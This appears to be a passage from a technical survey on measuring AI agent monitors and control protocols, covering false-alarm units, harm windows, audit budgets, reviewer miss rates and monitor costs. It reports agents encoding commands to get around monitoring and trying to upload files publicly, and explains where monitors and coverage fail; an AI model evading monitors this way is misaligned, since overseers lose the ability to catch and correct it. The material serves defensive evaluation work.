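False alarms within a run usually aren't independent. A run that manages passwords may trigger the monitor repeatedly, while one that formats spreadsheets never does. False alarms on 1% of actions would affect 1% of runs if the monitor flagged either every action in a run or none of them, and 50% of runs if no run had more than one false alarm. The firm can't work out the share of runs affected from the per-action rate alone.

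Dividing the run-level limit by the number of actions keeps false alarms within the limit however the actions depend on each other. But when false alarms cluster, this makes the threshold stricter than it needs to be, so the monitor misses attacks. A better method bases the threshold on the highest score in each run. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply it to agents whose runs may end in a wrong answer. They record the highest score that each successful run reaches at any step, and set the threshold so that few of these maxima exceed it. This works however the steps depend on each other, because the maximum already reflects that dependence. To be 95% confident of staying within a 2% limit, the firm would need at least 149 harmless runs, and for a 1% limit it would need at least 299. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that both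 methods keep to the limit for monitors that check an image generator at every step.

A run-level limit on false positives can make an alarm miss many failing runs. *CURA* (2026) tests alarms that aim to detect when a computer-using agent's run will fail. Over 200 random splits of the data, a 5% limit gave an average false-positive rate of 1.9%, and the alarm caught an average of 24% of failing runs. With a 10% limit, the averages were 5.6% and 41%.

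Catch rates also rise when the unit gets larger. If a harmful run contains five harmful actions and the monitor catches each with a probability of 50%, independently, it catches 97% of such runs. Some run-level catches are luck, since a monitor that flagged 1% of all actions at random would "catch" 39% of harmful runs with 50 actions. *trajectory-judge* (2026) warns that without matched clean runs, recall can suggest a detection ability that the monitor lacks. Longer runs are also more likely to be flagged by chance. In the misuse benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the harder decomposition runs average 42 messages and the harmless runs 28. Random flags that hit 10% of the harmless runs would hit about 15% of the longer ones, so the difference in length is too small to explain catch rates above 90%.

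The right unit for counting false alarms depends on what a flag does, and one monitor's rate can vary widely between units. Anthropic's auto mode wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless commands. If errors were independent, about 18% of sessions with 50 checked commands would contain at least one wrong refusal. Anthropic says wrong refusals would be a serious problem if each one ended the session. Instead, a session ends after three refusals in a row, which on the same assumption would happen by chance in about three in a million such sessions. The real figure is probably higher, because an agent that retries a similar command may get a similar refusal.

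When an alarm shuts down every agent at once, it makes sense to measure false alarms over the whole deployment. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) uses a suitable definition, which limits the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs. Even to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% for a single day, the firm would need a false alarm rate of about 0.0005% per run, 4,000 times lower than the rate it uses for review.

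Catching an attacker at least once is easier than catching every attempt. If an agent makes three attempts and the monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, it will catch at least one about 99% of the time. But it may catch only the third, after the first two have succeeded, and if all three use the same trick, it may miss them all.

### The harm window

A run-level catch rate counts a flag raised after the damage the same as one raised before it. Flagging a failure in time and locating it are both harder than judging whether one occurred. *FALAT* (2026), a system for tracing failures in agents' runs, identifies the agent at fault in 73.0% of a set of hand-crafted cases but the exact step in only 29.1%.

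Pramod and colleagues score timing with a harm window. It opens at the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one of their runs, the user wants a company's confidential financial data and spreads the job over many requests. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects employees' passwords and logs in to the company's portal. At message 67 it commits to mailing the data to the attacker, and at message 68 it issues the command. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. The draft at message 14 falls outside it because a draft counts as harmless under the labelling rules until the agent sends it.

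Only the first flag in a run counts, and it can come before, inside or after the window. The catch rate therefore splits into three parts:

P(flag | harmful) = P(early | harmful) + P(timely | harmful) + P(late | harmful)

The monitor's task is now to maximise the timely part. On harmless runs, any flag is still a false alarm.

On injection attacks, the timely rate is close to the catch rate for the best monitors. The window is usually two messages, the agent's decision to obey the injected instruction and the command that follows. The monitor that judges the agent's current action first flags the run inside this window in 95% of harmful runs. Decomposition attacks are spread over many requests and have a median window of ten messages, but the monitors catch far fewer of them in time. With false positives limited to 10%, the monitor that judges the intent behind the tasks flags 96% of harmful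 runs, but at most 17% inside the window. On Gemma 4, the best monitor scores suspicious quotations and flags 50% inside the window.

The 96% and the 17% come from different thresholds. Lowering the threshold can only add catches, but it can also move a run's first flag from inside the window to before it. Pramod and colleagues therefore chose the best threshold for each measure separately. They also tested one threshold per monitor, set on held-out harmless runs, which gives a consistent breakdown for decomposition attacks:

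| What the monitor sees and judges | False-positive rate | Early | Timely | Late | Never flagged | Timely, at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 8.6% | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation; the intent behind the tasks | 8.0% | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation; the agent's current action | 13.0% | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 43.3% |
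| Suspicious quotations picked out by another model call | 8.0% | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 49.5% |

At its held-out threshold, the intent-judging monitor catches 94% of harmful runs but is on time in only 4%. All four monitors rarely flag late, so nearly all the lost credit comes from flags raised before the window.

Across the 500 random splits, average catch rates barely changed, but timely rates on Gemma fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The monitor that sees only the current message averaged 33% and the one that judges the current action averaged 26%, although the latter was ten points ahead when both used their best thresholds. A firm's choice between those two would therefore depend on which figures it used, but the quotation monitor beat both in either case.

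The higher figures may still be achievable despite the 12-point drop. The held-out rule aims to flag 10% of harmless runs, the most the limit allows, but a firm that cared about timing could choose a stricter threshold. To find it, the firm would need a separate set of harmful runs with labelled windows, because harmless traffic can't be used to measure when flags arrive in an attack.

### Whether early flags are mistakes

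*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure, the share of *detected* runs in which the first flag comes within three steps after the agent first goes wrong. In its tests, a set of 847 pattern-matching rules caught 86% of harmful runs, but only 23% of those catches were on time, about the same as random timing would give. More than three-quarters of the rules' alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. Because the score leaves out missed runs, a monitor that caught only one attack in a hundred, but caught it on time, would score 100%. Felicia and colleagues point out that multiplying the timely share by the catch rate corrects this. For the pattern-matching rules, the result is about 20%, which is the share of all harmful runs flagged on time and the same kind of figure as the timely rate in the misuse benchmark.

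*SafetyDrift* (2026), by contrast, counts early flags as successes. Its monitor flagged 36 of 38 runs that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and 4 of 34 safe runs. If the harm window opened at the violation, most of these catches would get no credit.

The value of an early flag depends on how the protocol responds to it. If staff read runs only after they finish, they see the same transcript whether the flag came at message 14 or message 25, so the untimed catch rate is the better measure. If a flag stops the agent immediately, an early one prevents the whole attack. A monitor that flags early may also stop harmless work that looks similar, such as a security team drafting a phishing exercise, but the false-positive rate already counts this if the test set includes that kind of work. Early flags do the most harm when a person checks a run in progress, sees only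 a draft email, and clears it. A second flag at message 25 might bring the reviewer back, but the metric counts only the first flag.

Pramod and colleagues examined what caused 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation for the attack, such as forging a document or searching for a target's credentials. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label had come too late. Only one had no good reason behind it. With a sample this small, the true share of baseless early flags could be from about 1% to 23%, but most early flags do seem to reflect real evidence of an attack. The researchers therefore describe the timely rate as a lower bound on detection.

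Much of the intent-judging monitor's low score comes from where the window opens. It also scores the user's messages, and it often flags the harmful request, one message before the agent agrees to it. The window can open only on an agent's message, so this early flag gets no credit. When the researchers counted only scores on the agent's messages, the monitor's best timely rate rose from 17% to 41%, close to the action-judging monitor's 43%.

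Opening the window four messages sooner, as a grace period, raised the timely rates of five monitors by 14 to 27 points at the best thresholds. Their order didn't change, so the ranking doesn't depend on the exact opening message. With 16 messages of grace, two pairs of monitors swapped places, and all five timely rates came within 7 to 20 points of the monitors' untimed catch rates. Harmful runs in the main set average about 30 messages, so with a grace period that long, the timely rate hardly measures timing.

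### Disagreement about the labels

The window also depends on when harm is judged to begin. For decomposition attacks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 judged this by reading each run without seeing the attacker's stated goal or the dataset's own label. It had to choose a message in which the agent announces its next step, because a flag there can still prevent the action.

Forty of the runs got a second reading. Another instance of Claude Opus 5 chose exactly the same message in 37. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, chose the same message in 27 (67.5%) and came within one announcement in 30. The two models disagreed mainly about whether an action was harmful. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is the better test, because two instances of one model may make the same mistakes even when they apply the rules consistently. It is still a rough test, since with 40 runs the 95% interval for exact agreement is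 about 52% to 80%.

Human reviewers can be more consistent, at least on simpler cases. Felicia and colleagues had annotators with security backgrounds review every run. They report a kappa of 0.82 for agreement on the step where the agent goes wrong. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with the 67.5%. Their runs are also shorter, at about 13 steps, and their generator introduced the violation at a chosen step.

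Uncertain labels matter less when the difference between monitors is large. The grace-period test suggests that moving the start of the window by a message or two could not explain the gap between the intent-judging monitor's 4% and the quotation monitor's 38%. But a gap of three or four percentage points could easily come from the choice of labeller.

### When the agent refuses

When a user asks for something harmful and the agent refuses, it is unclear whether a monitor that still flags the run has made an error. To test such cases, Pramod and colleagues took 548 harmful decomposition runs, cut each one just before the agent committed to its first harmful act, and added a refusal. At thresholds that flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless runs, the monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these refused runs on most models.

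Almost all of those flags came before the refusal, while the agent was still helping with preparation. The intent-judging monitor, however, gave the refusal itself a score of 8 or more out of 10 on most models, apparently because declining to help with fraud confirms that the user wants fraud. It flagged 82% to 99% of the refused runs on nine of the ten models that ran it.

The action-judging monitors could usually tell the difference between refusing and complying. In a related test, Pramod and colleagues compared 582 pairs of runs that were identical until the agent either refused the final harmful step or took it. On Gemma, the monitor that judges the current action gave the harmful step a higher score in 561 pairs and tied in the other 21. It still flagged 79% of the runs that ended in refusal, because it had already seen something above its threshold. (In this test the agent refused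 only at the end, so some of those flags were on earlier acts that really were harmful.)

A monitor's catch rate and false-positive rate can both depend on how an evaluator classifies refused runs. Suppose the firm adds 100 refused runs to its test and the monitor flags 40 of them. If all 100 count as harmless, the catch rate stays at 80% and the false-positive rate rises from 2% to about 2.4%. If all 100 count as harmful, the false-positive rate stays at 2%, but the catch rate falls to 60%, because the monitor has now caught 120 of 200 harmful runs.

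Pramod and colleagues count flags raised before any harm as false positives. The agent was about to refuse, so the flag prevents nothing and takes up a review that the firm could have used on a real attack. This makes sense for a protocol meant to check the agent, since the agent behaved well. A firm that also wants to find malicious users has reason to treat these flags as useful warnings, because someone who is refused help with fraud may rephrase the request and succeed. The researchers accept that a monitor focused on the request has grounds for suspicion.

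Refused runs are best reported as a third row of the table, with their own flag rate, so that readers can count them either way. The firm can then work out how many of its reviews they would take up. If 1% of its daily runs were refusals of this kind and the monitor flagged 40% of them, they would take up 40 of its 200 reviews. A false-positive rate measured on the firm's ordinary traffic already includes those 40 flags, but one from a benchmark whose harmless half contains only innocent requests leaves them out.

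## Human audit budgets

The firm's 200 reviews a day have so far served as a 2% limit on false positives. An audit budget can take other forms, and the form can change a monitor's measured catch rate. The firm also has to decide which runs to review and how much protection to expect, given that reviewers sometimes miss attacks in the runs they review.

### Four ways to state a budget

| Form of budget | At the firm today | If the number of runs doubles |
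|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless traffic | 2% of harmless runs | 400 false alarms a day |
| Share of all traffic | 2% of all runs | 400 reviews a day |
| Cases per day | 200 reviews | 200 reviews, or 1% of runs |
| Reviewer hours | 20 hours, at six minutes a review | 20 hours, or 1% of runs if a review still takes six minutes |

Audit budgets stated as shares suit a benchmark because they don't depend on how much traffic a firm has. Budgets stated as counts or hours describe how much the staff can review. If the firm's agents did twice as much work and the firm hired no more reviewers, it would have to raise the threshold from 7 to 9 to stay within 200 reviews, and the catch rate would fall from 80% to 58%.

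Hours are the most realistic unit when runs differ in length. If the flagged runs are long and take 15 minutes each to review, 20 hours cover only 80 reviews, and the firm again has to use a threshold of 9. The flagged runs could easily be long, since long runs give a monitor more chances to raise a flag.

Pramod and colleagues state their budget as a share of harmless traffic because a firm can set it in advance using only the scores of harmless runs. The control research that inspired this budget nominally capped all flagged traffic, both harmless and harmful, at 2%. In ordinary use the two budgets are almost the same because nearly every flag is a false alarm. With one attack a day, the firm's monitor flags about 200 harmless runs and, on average, 0.8 harmful ones.

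### Caps on all items in a test set

The two versions come apart when a test set contains many attacks. Take a benchmark of 1,000 items, half of them harmful, with a budget of 2% of all items. The monitor may flag 20 items. Even if all 20 are attacks, it has caught 20 out of 500, or 4%. No monitor can do better, and a perfect one would look almost useless. In general, if the budget is a share B of all items and a share π of them is harmful, then

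highest possible catch rate = B ÷ π (or 100%, if B is larger than π)

A milder version of the problem is harder to notice. The firm's test set has 100 harmful runs and 10,000 harmless ones, so a cap of 2% of all runs allows 202 flags. At a threshold of 7, the monitor flags 280 runs, 80 of them harmful, which exceeds the cap. At a threshold of 8, it flags 180, 70 of them harmful. An evaluator who applied the cap to the whole test set would therefore report a catch rate of 70%, although the same monitor catches 80% under a 2% false-positive limit.

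Applying the cap to harmless items alone avoids this. Alternatively, the evaluator can work out the share of traffic that the monitor would flag at a realistic base rate:

flagged share = π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

On some days, the cap on all traffic is the one that matters. If a fault in a new model made 300 of the firm's 10,000 runs harmful, a threshold of 7 would flag 240 of them, along with 194 harmless runs. The staff could read fewer than half of the 434 flagged runs, although the false-positive rate would still be 2%.

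### Which cases to read first

The firm gets the most from its reviews by ranking cases on their likelihood ratio, which compares how often a score occurs in harmful and harmless runs:

likelihood ratio = P(score | harmful) ÷ P(score | harmless)

The firm can calculate it from the test results it already has:

| Score | Share of harmful runs | Share of harmless runs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
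| 10 | 40% | 0.2% | 200 |
| 9 | 18% | 0.4% | 45 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.5% | 24 |
| 7 | 10% | 0.9% | 11 |
| 6 | 6% | 2.5% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5% | 4.5% | 1.1 |

According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, flagging the cases with the highest likelihood ratios catches at least as many attacks as any other rule with the same false-positive rate. For example, suppose the firm could handle only 110 false alarms a day, enough to read every run that scores 8 or more. If it skipped half of the 9s, it would avoid 20 false alarms but lower its catch rate by 9 percentage points. Reading enough 7s to produce 20 false alarms would recover only about 2 of those points.

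In this table the ratio falls steadily as the score falls, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by ratio. The two orders can differ when a score means different things for different kinds of work. If security audits often score 9 for innocent reasons and spreadsheet tasks almost never score above 3, a spreadsheet run that scores 7 may deserve review before a security audit that scores 9.

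A run can have a high ratio and still be unlikely to be harmful. If one run in 10,000 is an attack, even a run that scores 10 has only about a 2% chance of being harmful.

When the budget is in hours, the firm should divide each case's ratio by its reading time. A five-minute case with a ratio of 45 yields more per minute than a twenty-minute case with a ratio of 100. The firm may also want to weight cases by how much damage they could do, which an ordinary catch rate does not account for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and keeping human review for irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact ones. A protocol that follows this advice could prevent more damage but score lower on a benchmark that counts every attack equally.

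### Paying for a second monitor

Monitors cost money too, and Pramod and colleagues work out how the cost grows. A monitor that sees only the current message reads each message once. One that sees the whole conversation and gives a score at every message has to reread the conversation so far each time, so a run of 40 equally long messages takes 820 message readings instead of 40. Averaging several scores, or letting the monitor reason at length, multiplies the cost of the text it writes.

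It therefore makes sense to run a cheap monitor on everything and an expensive one only where its answer could change the decision. *Optimally Combining Probe Monitors and Black Box Monitors* (2025) works through an example. The cheap monitor is a probe, which reads the AI's internal activations and costs a millionth of a dollar per output. The expensive one reads the AI's text and costs $1, and a human audit costs $20. The budget is an average of $1 per harmless output. The calculation ignores spending on harmful outputs because they are rare.

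Two simple plans use up the whole dollar. Running the expensive monitor on every output leaves nothing for audits. Relying on the probe alone pays for audits of 5% of harmless outputs, but the probe has to choose them without help. The best plan in the example lies in between:

- If the probe's score is below −0.01, the protocol lets the output through.
- If the score is above 2.18, it sends the output straight to an audit.
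- If the score is between the two, it runs the second monitor and decides from both scores together.

The middle band contains 19.6% of harmless outputs, so the second monitor costs an average of $0.196. The remaining $0.804 pays for audits of about 4% of harmless outputs. At that audit rate, the protocol catches 93.7% of harmful outputs. Running the second monitor on outputs with very low probe scores would waste money, because even an alarming answer would not justify an audit.

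The method tries many possible bands with each order of calling the monitors. For each plan, it calculates how much money is left for audits, sets the likelihood-ratio cutoff that spends all of it, and measures the catch rate. It then keeps the plan with the highest catch rate. The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of monitors, but the search is practical for two to four monitors. A firm that cannot move money between computing and staff has fewer plans to compare.

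*Optimally Combining Probe Monitors and Black Box Monitors* applies an algorithm from *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (2025), which tested it on a code review task. In that test, the algorithm more than doubled the catch rate of a naive baseline, and using two monitors could beat using either one alone. This result is evidence for the allocation method but not for a particular level of safety, because a doubled catch rate can still be low.

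The 93.7% is probably a little optimistic, because the example estimates the likelihood ratios and measures the catch rate on the same data. Fitting the data closely can also produce odd rules that audit one output but skip another with higher suspicion scores. In the discussion below the post, its author smoothed the estimates until this stopped happening. The catch rate fell only from 93.79% to 93.19%, and the author would prefer the smoother rule in real use.

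A first-stage filter also limits what the whole protocol can catch, because the second stage never sees what the first doesn't flag. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests and training. A first scan looked for signs such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reviewed those. Human reviewers would have needed 920,000 hours at six minutes per transcript. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but it could not have found an incident that left none of the signs the first scan looked for.

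### Average budgets and daily limits

An average budget lets a protocol audit one output heavily and the next not at all, but human reviewers have a fixed number of hours each day. Even if the firm's false alarms were independent and averaged 200 a day, the daily number would typically vary by about 14 and would exceed 200 on nearly half of days.

If the staff dropped whatever they hadn't read by the evening, they would lose about 3% of flags, which is tolerable. To limit overflows to one day in a hundred, the firm would have to aim for about 170 flags a day. If it did this by flagging only a random part of the runs that score 7, its catch rate would be about 77% instead of 80%.

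Flags tend to come in bursts, for example when the firm adopts a new tool that confuses the monitor. Suppose staff can review 200 flags a day, flags average 180 a day, and one day brings 400. The staff finish that day with 200 unread, and with 20 reviews to spare each day they need ten days to clear the backlog. If they read the oldest flags first, a new flag early in those ten days waits about a day, which is longer than the agent in the OpenAI incident of September 2026 took to do its work (less than three hours).

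Reading the highest-ranked cases first protects the urgent ones but can leave others waiting indefinitely, so it is worth measuring how long cases have been in the queue as well as the catch rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking this along with approvals per hour, the time spent on each case, and how often reviewers escalate or override. It also recommends a maximum load per reviewer. Above that load, the firm has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Otherwise reviewers may keep up by reading faster, and the reviews will get worse without any increase in waiting times.

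A catch rate measured on stored transcripts leaves out the delay between an attack and its detection, which GovAI asks companies to report. To include time spent in the review queue, an evaluator can replay a month of flags at their original times, with staged attacks among them, and count how many of those attacks a reviewer opens within a set number of hours.

### Random audits

A monitor cannot direct reviewers to the attacks it misses, but a random audit can still find them. If a share f of cases are failures, one random audit finds no failure with probability 1 − f, and n audits all find none with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one with probability d, the firm needs

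n = ln(1 − d) ÷ ln(1 − f)

rounded up to a whole number. The earlier rule of dividing 3 by the number of items comes from the same calculation with d at 95%.

| Share of cases that are failures | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 23,025 | 46,050 |

The first three rows match figures used to plan a different kind of audit in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from an AI. If they can't, any release that depends on the work has to wait. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects were poorly understood, 17 random audits would almost certainly reveal it.

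Random audits work well for common failures like these, but for attacks that make up one run in 10,000, the 46,050 audits in the table would take the firm about 230 days. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to select cases by signs of risk when failures are rarer, but still choose some at random to track trends. They also require auditors to complete every randomly selected audit, because the results would no longer represent all cases if auditors could drop the ones that looked fine.

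Like the confidence intervals, the formula assumes independent cases, so the runs should come from separate coding sessions. When the pool is small, fewer audits are enough. If a laboratory finishes 40 projects in a quarter and 10 are poorly understood, 13 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one of the 10.

The firm can combine random and targeted review. If it spent 180 reviews a day on the most suspicious runs and 20 on a random sample, its catch rate would fall from 80% to about 78%. Over 23 days, the random sample would give it a 99% chance of noticing any kind of harm that affected 1% of runs, including kinds the monitor doesn't detect.

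Reports from employees and users add information without requiring a sample. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, develops this idea for content moderation. If people report items that the system let through, and a second review confirms that the items broke the rules, the number of confirmed reports is a lower bound on the system's misses. The bound holds even if the people who report are unrepresentative, because any misses they don't report only make the true number larger. But an absence of reports doesn't prove that there were no misses, since people may not have noticed them.

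### When reviewers miss attacks

Papers on monitors usually count an attack as stopped once the monitor flags it. That assumes a perfect reviewer. If the monitor flags 90% of attacks and reviewers recognise 70% of those they read, the protocol stops

0.90 × 0.70 = 63%

The second factor must be the recognition rate on *flagged* attacks. Reviewers might do better on attacks that are easy for a monitor to catch, and a rate from a general test could be too low or too high.

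At the same 70% recognition rate, the firm would stop 56% of attacks instead of 80%. It would also need 656 random audits instead of 459 to have a 99% chance of recognising a failure that affects 1% of cases.

Little has been published on how often reviewers miss attacks by AI agents. In Anthropic's staged test, paid testers refused dangerous commands only 13.6% of the time. If reviewers recognised flagged attacks at the same rate, a monitor that flags 90% of attacks would result in only 12% of all attacks being stopped. Trained reviewers who know that a monitor has flagged a case should do much better than testers approving routine requests, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how often such reviewers recognise attacks.

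Bodkin and colleagues measured how much attention reviewers gave code, rather than how much they missed. They found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code was growing while human review comments per line were falling. Accounts that run many automated agents received far fewer comments per line. This is only indirect evidence that reviewers are missing more, because fewer comments could partly reflect cleaner code.

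Attacks are harder to recognize when they are rare. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. Reading a transcript is a different task, but the firm's reviewers face similar conditions, with perhaps one real attack among 200 flags a day. Adding staged attacks to the queue makes attacks less rare and lets the firm measure the recognition rate. Five a day would take up 2.5% of the firm's reviews and produce 150 results in a month, enough to estimate a rate near 70% to within about seven percentage points.

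A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If two reviewers each independently recognised 70% of attacks, together they would recognise 91%. Agarwal and colleagues warn that reviewers, auditors and automated systems often work from the same rules and training. If the rules are wrong, all of them will make the same error, which a larger sample will not expose.

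Reviews can also fail to change the outcome. Agarwal and colleagues cite a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of its draft decisions for an extra quality review. Researchers compared the reviews with the cases' later outcomes on appeal and found that review had no appreciable effect on how often cases came back from appeal. Legal decisions are very different from AI transcripts, but the example shows why the number of completed reviews is a poor measure of safety.

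Assuming a perfect reviewer also hides the choice between many short reviews and fewer long ones. Suppose reviewers recognise 70% of attacks in six minutes and 85% in ten. With 20 hours, the firm can do 200 short reviews at a threshold of 7 and stop 56% of attacks, or up to 120 long reviews at a threshold of 8, where the monitor catches 70%, and stop nearly 60%. A paper that treated every review as perfect would recommend the first plan.

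It also hides reviewers' false alarms. If reviewers wrongly escalated 5% of the harmless runs they read, the firm would have ten mistaken escalations a day, compared with about one correct escalation every two days. Whoever receives the escalations might soon stop taking them seriously.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. The monitor, which then ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, received all of an agent's inputs, actions and chain of thought. In about five months it covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity.

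"Tens of millions" means at least 10 million, so there was at most one moderate alert for every 10,000 runs. The 2% budget usual in control research would have meant at least 200,000 reviews over the same period, or more than 1,300 a day, compared with about seven moderate alerts a day. A result measured at a 2% false-positive rate therefore comes from a monitor set to flag a much larger share of runs than the one that produced these alerts.

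The alert rate is an upper limit on the rate of false alarms, because some alerts were correct. For example, OpenAI found agents that had encoded commands to get around monitoring and others that had tried to upload files to the public internet. At the moderate level, false alarms affected no more than about 0.01% of runs.

The number of alerts doesn't measure how many attacks the monitor missed. A strict threshold produces few alerts whether or not attacks are common. The monitor in the earlier extrapolation would catch only about 5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.01% if its curve stayed straight. OpenAI's monitor may be far better than that, but neither the number of alerts nor the finding that it flagged everything employees had reported independently is enough to tell. In the terms of Agarwal and colleagues, that finding means that the lower bound on misses is zero.

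The count also leaves out alerts at other levels and the work done on each alert. OpenAI says it sends more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. To estimate the audit budget from alerts, an outsider would need to know how many reached a person, how long each took to read, and how often the reviewer agreed with the monitor.

OpenAI said that its monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups. If the same share applies to runs, about 10,000 of every 10 million runs went unmonitored, which is ten times the number of moderate alerts. Those runs may not be typical, since an unusual setup could also lack other safeguards. GovAI recommends that companies report coverage separately for each type of deployment, because a single average can hide a small, risky group.

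A gap in coverage can make an audit budget irrelevant. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off the blocking of dangerous biological content and stopped the system from recording flagged chats or sending them for review. Anthropic later ran a model over every message people sent in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. The imaginary firm's staff could read that many in six days. However many reviewers Anthropic had, they could not have caught any of these transcripts at the time, because the flags never reached them.

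OpenAI has since changed what happens after a flag. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that work for hours or days. The monitor follows the whole run as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. This shifts part of the review from a central team to users, who know the task best but also want it finished. A count of staff reviews leaves out the time users spend.

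To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It did not report a catch rate or the number of pauses. OpenAI said the first version was deliberately cautious and that it had been adjusting the system to interrupt users less. These changes could alter the catch rate, so OpenAI would have to repeat the test after each one.

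In August 2026 OpenAI was adding multi-stage automated investigators and classifiers that read a model's activations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. When automated investigators close most alerts, the number of alerts no longer indicates how much work people have to do. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at Anthropic review only about one flag in 2,000.

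## Usefulness and the safety-usefulness curve

The firm's staff read flagged runs after the agent has finished, so the 200 daily false alarms take up review time but don't interrupt the agent's work. If the monitor stopped flagged runs instead, those false alarms would interrupt 2% of the honest tasks. The catch rate and false-positive rate would be the same under both protocols, so the firm has to measure usefulness separately.

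### What a protocol can cost

Evaluators use several measures of usefulness, and each leaves something out:

| Measure | How to compute it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest tasks completed | Tasks done correctly under the protocol ÷ honest tasks attempted | Delay and expense |
| Harmless requests not blocked | 1 − (harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests) | Worse answers, and tasks that fail later |
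| Delay | Extra time per task compared with no protocol | Whether anyone was waiting for the result |
| Computing cost | Extra computation ÷ computation without the protocol | Staff time |
| Slowdown of the developer's work | Rate of progress with the protocol ÷ rate without it | Little, but it is hard to measure directly |

The choice can matter a lot when oversight delays work. Suppose the firm holds every flagged run until someone has read it, and the wait is three hours. Averaged over all harmless runs, the delay is only 3.6 minutes. If the runs are independent, the agents can do other work while they wait, and the firm loses little. But if a project needs 50 runs of 20 minutes each, one after another, it has a 64% chance of at least one wait, and its average duration rises from just under 17 hours to nearly 20. The firm's progress on such projects falls to about 85% of its former speed.

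An evaluator can convert extra computation into lost work in a similar way. If the firm has a fixed amount of computing power and the protocol increases the computation each task needs by a fraction c, the firm can do 1 ÷ (1 + c) as many tasks. An overhead of 25% therefore leaves 80% of the work. If the firm can buy more computing power, it loses money instead of work. Review also takes labour, but an evaluator who has already fixed an audit budget should not subtract that labour again from usefulness.

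Some monitors don't reduce usefulness. For example, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude's self-assessment system flags conversations for later investigation and blocks nothing, so it adds no refusals.

### Blocked, delivered and downgraded

A protocol can let every harmless request through while many of the tasks still fail. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) measured both request approval and task completion on the same runs. Its protocol guards against malicious Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task. Before the run, a language model writes a "ticket" stating who may receive the task's output, what the output must be, and how many times the agent may send it. A simple program that doesn't use a language model then checks everything the agent tries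 to send against the ticket. The researchers ran malicious Skills and harmless counterparts on the same tasks.

The program blocked none of the harmless runs, but only 68.4% of them delivered the required output (the published percentages imply 26 of 38). Most of the failures were probably the agent's own, because without any protocol it delivered in 66.7% of harmless runs. Comparing these two delivery rates is more useful than reporting either program figure alone, since a reader might think the user always gets the output because nothing was blocked, or might blame the protocol for losing a third of the work.

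The definition of "blocked" can also miss lost outputs. Gao and colleagues count a run as blocked if the program refuses a correctly formatted output addressed to the right recipient and never lets one through. A run would not count as blocked if the program refused a software download the agent needed and the agent then gave up. The program refused 1,473 requests across the malicious and harmless runs, so such losses are possible, and only the delivery rate would show them.

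The two measures can also rank protocols differently. A simpler protocol with a fixed list of permitted recipients blocked 5.7% of harmless runs, so it looks worse than the tickets by that measure. But it delivered in 76.7% of all runs, malicious and harmless, compared with 71.1% for the tickets and 67.1% without a protocol. These gaps could easily be due to chance. For 26 deliveries in 38 runs, the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 81%. The experiment therefore showed no loss of useful work, but it could not have ruled out a loss of ten percentage points.

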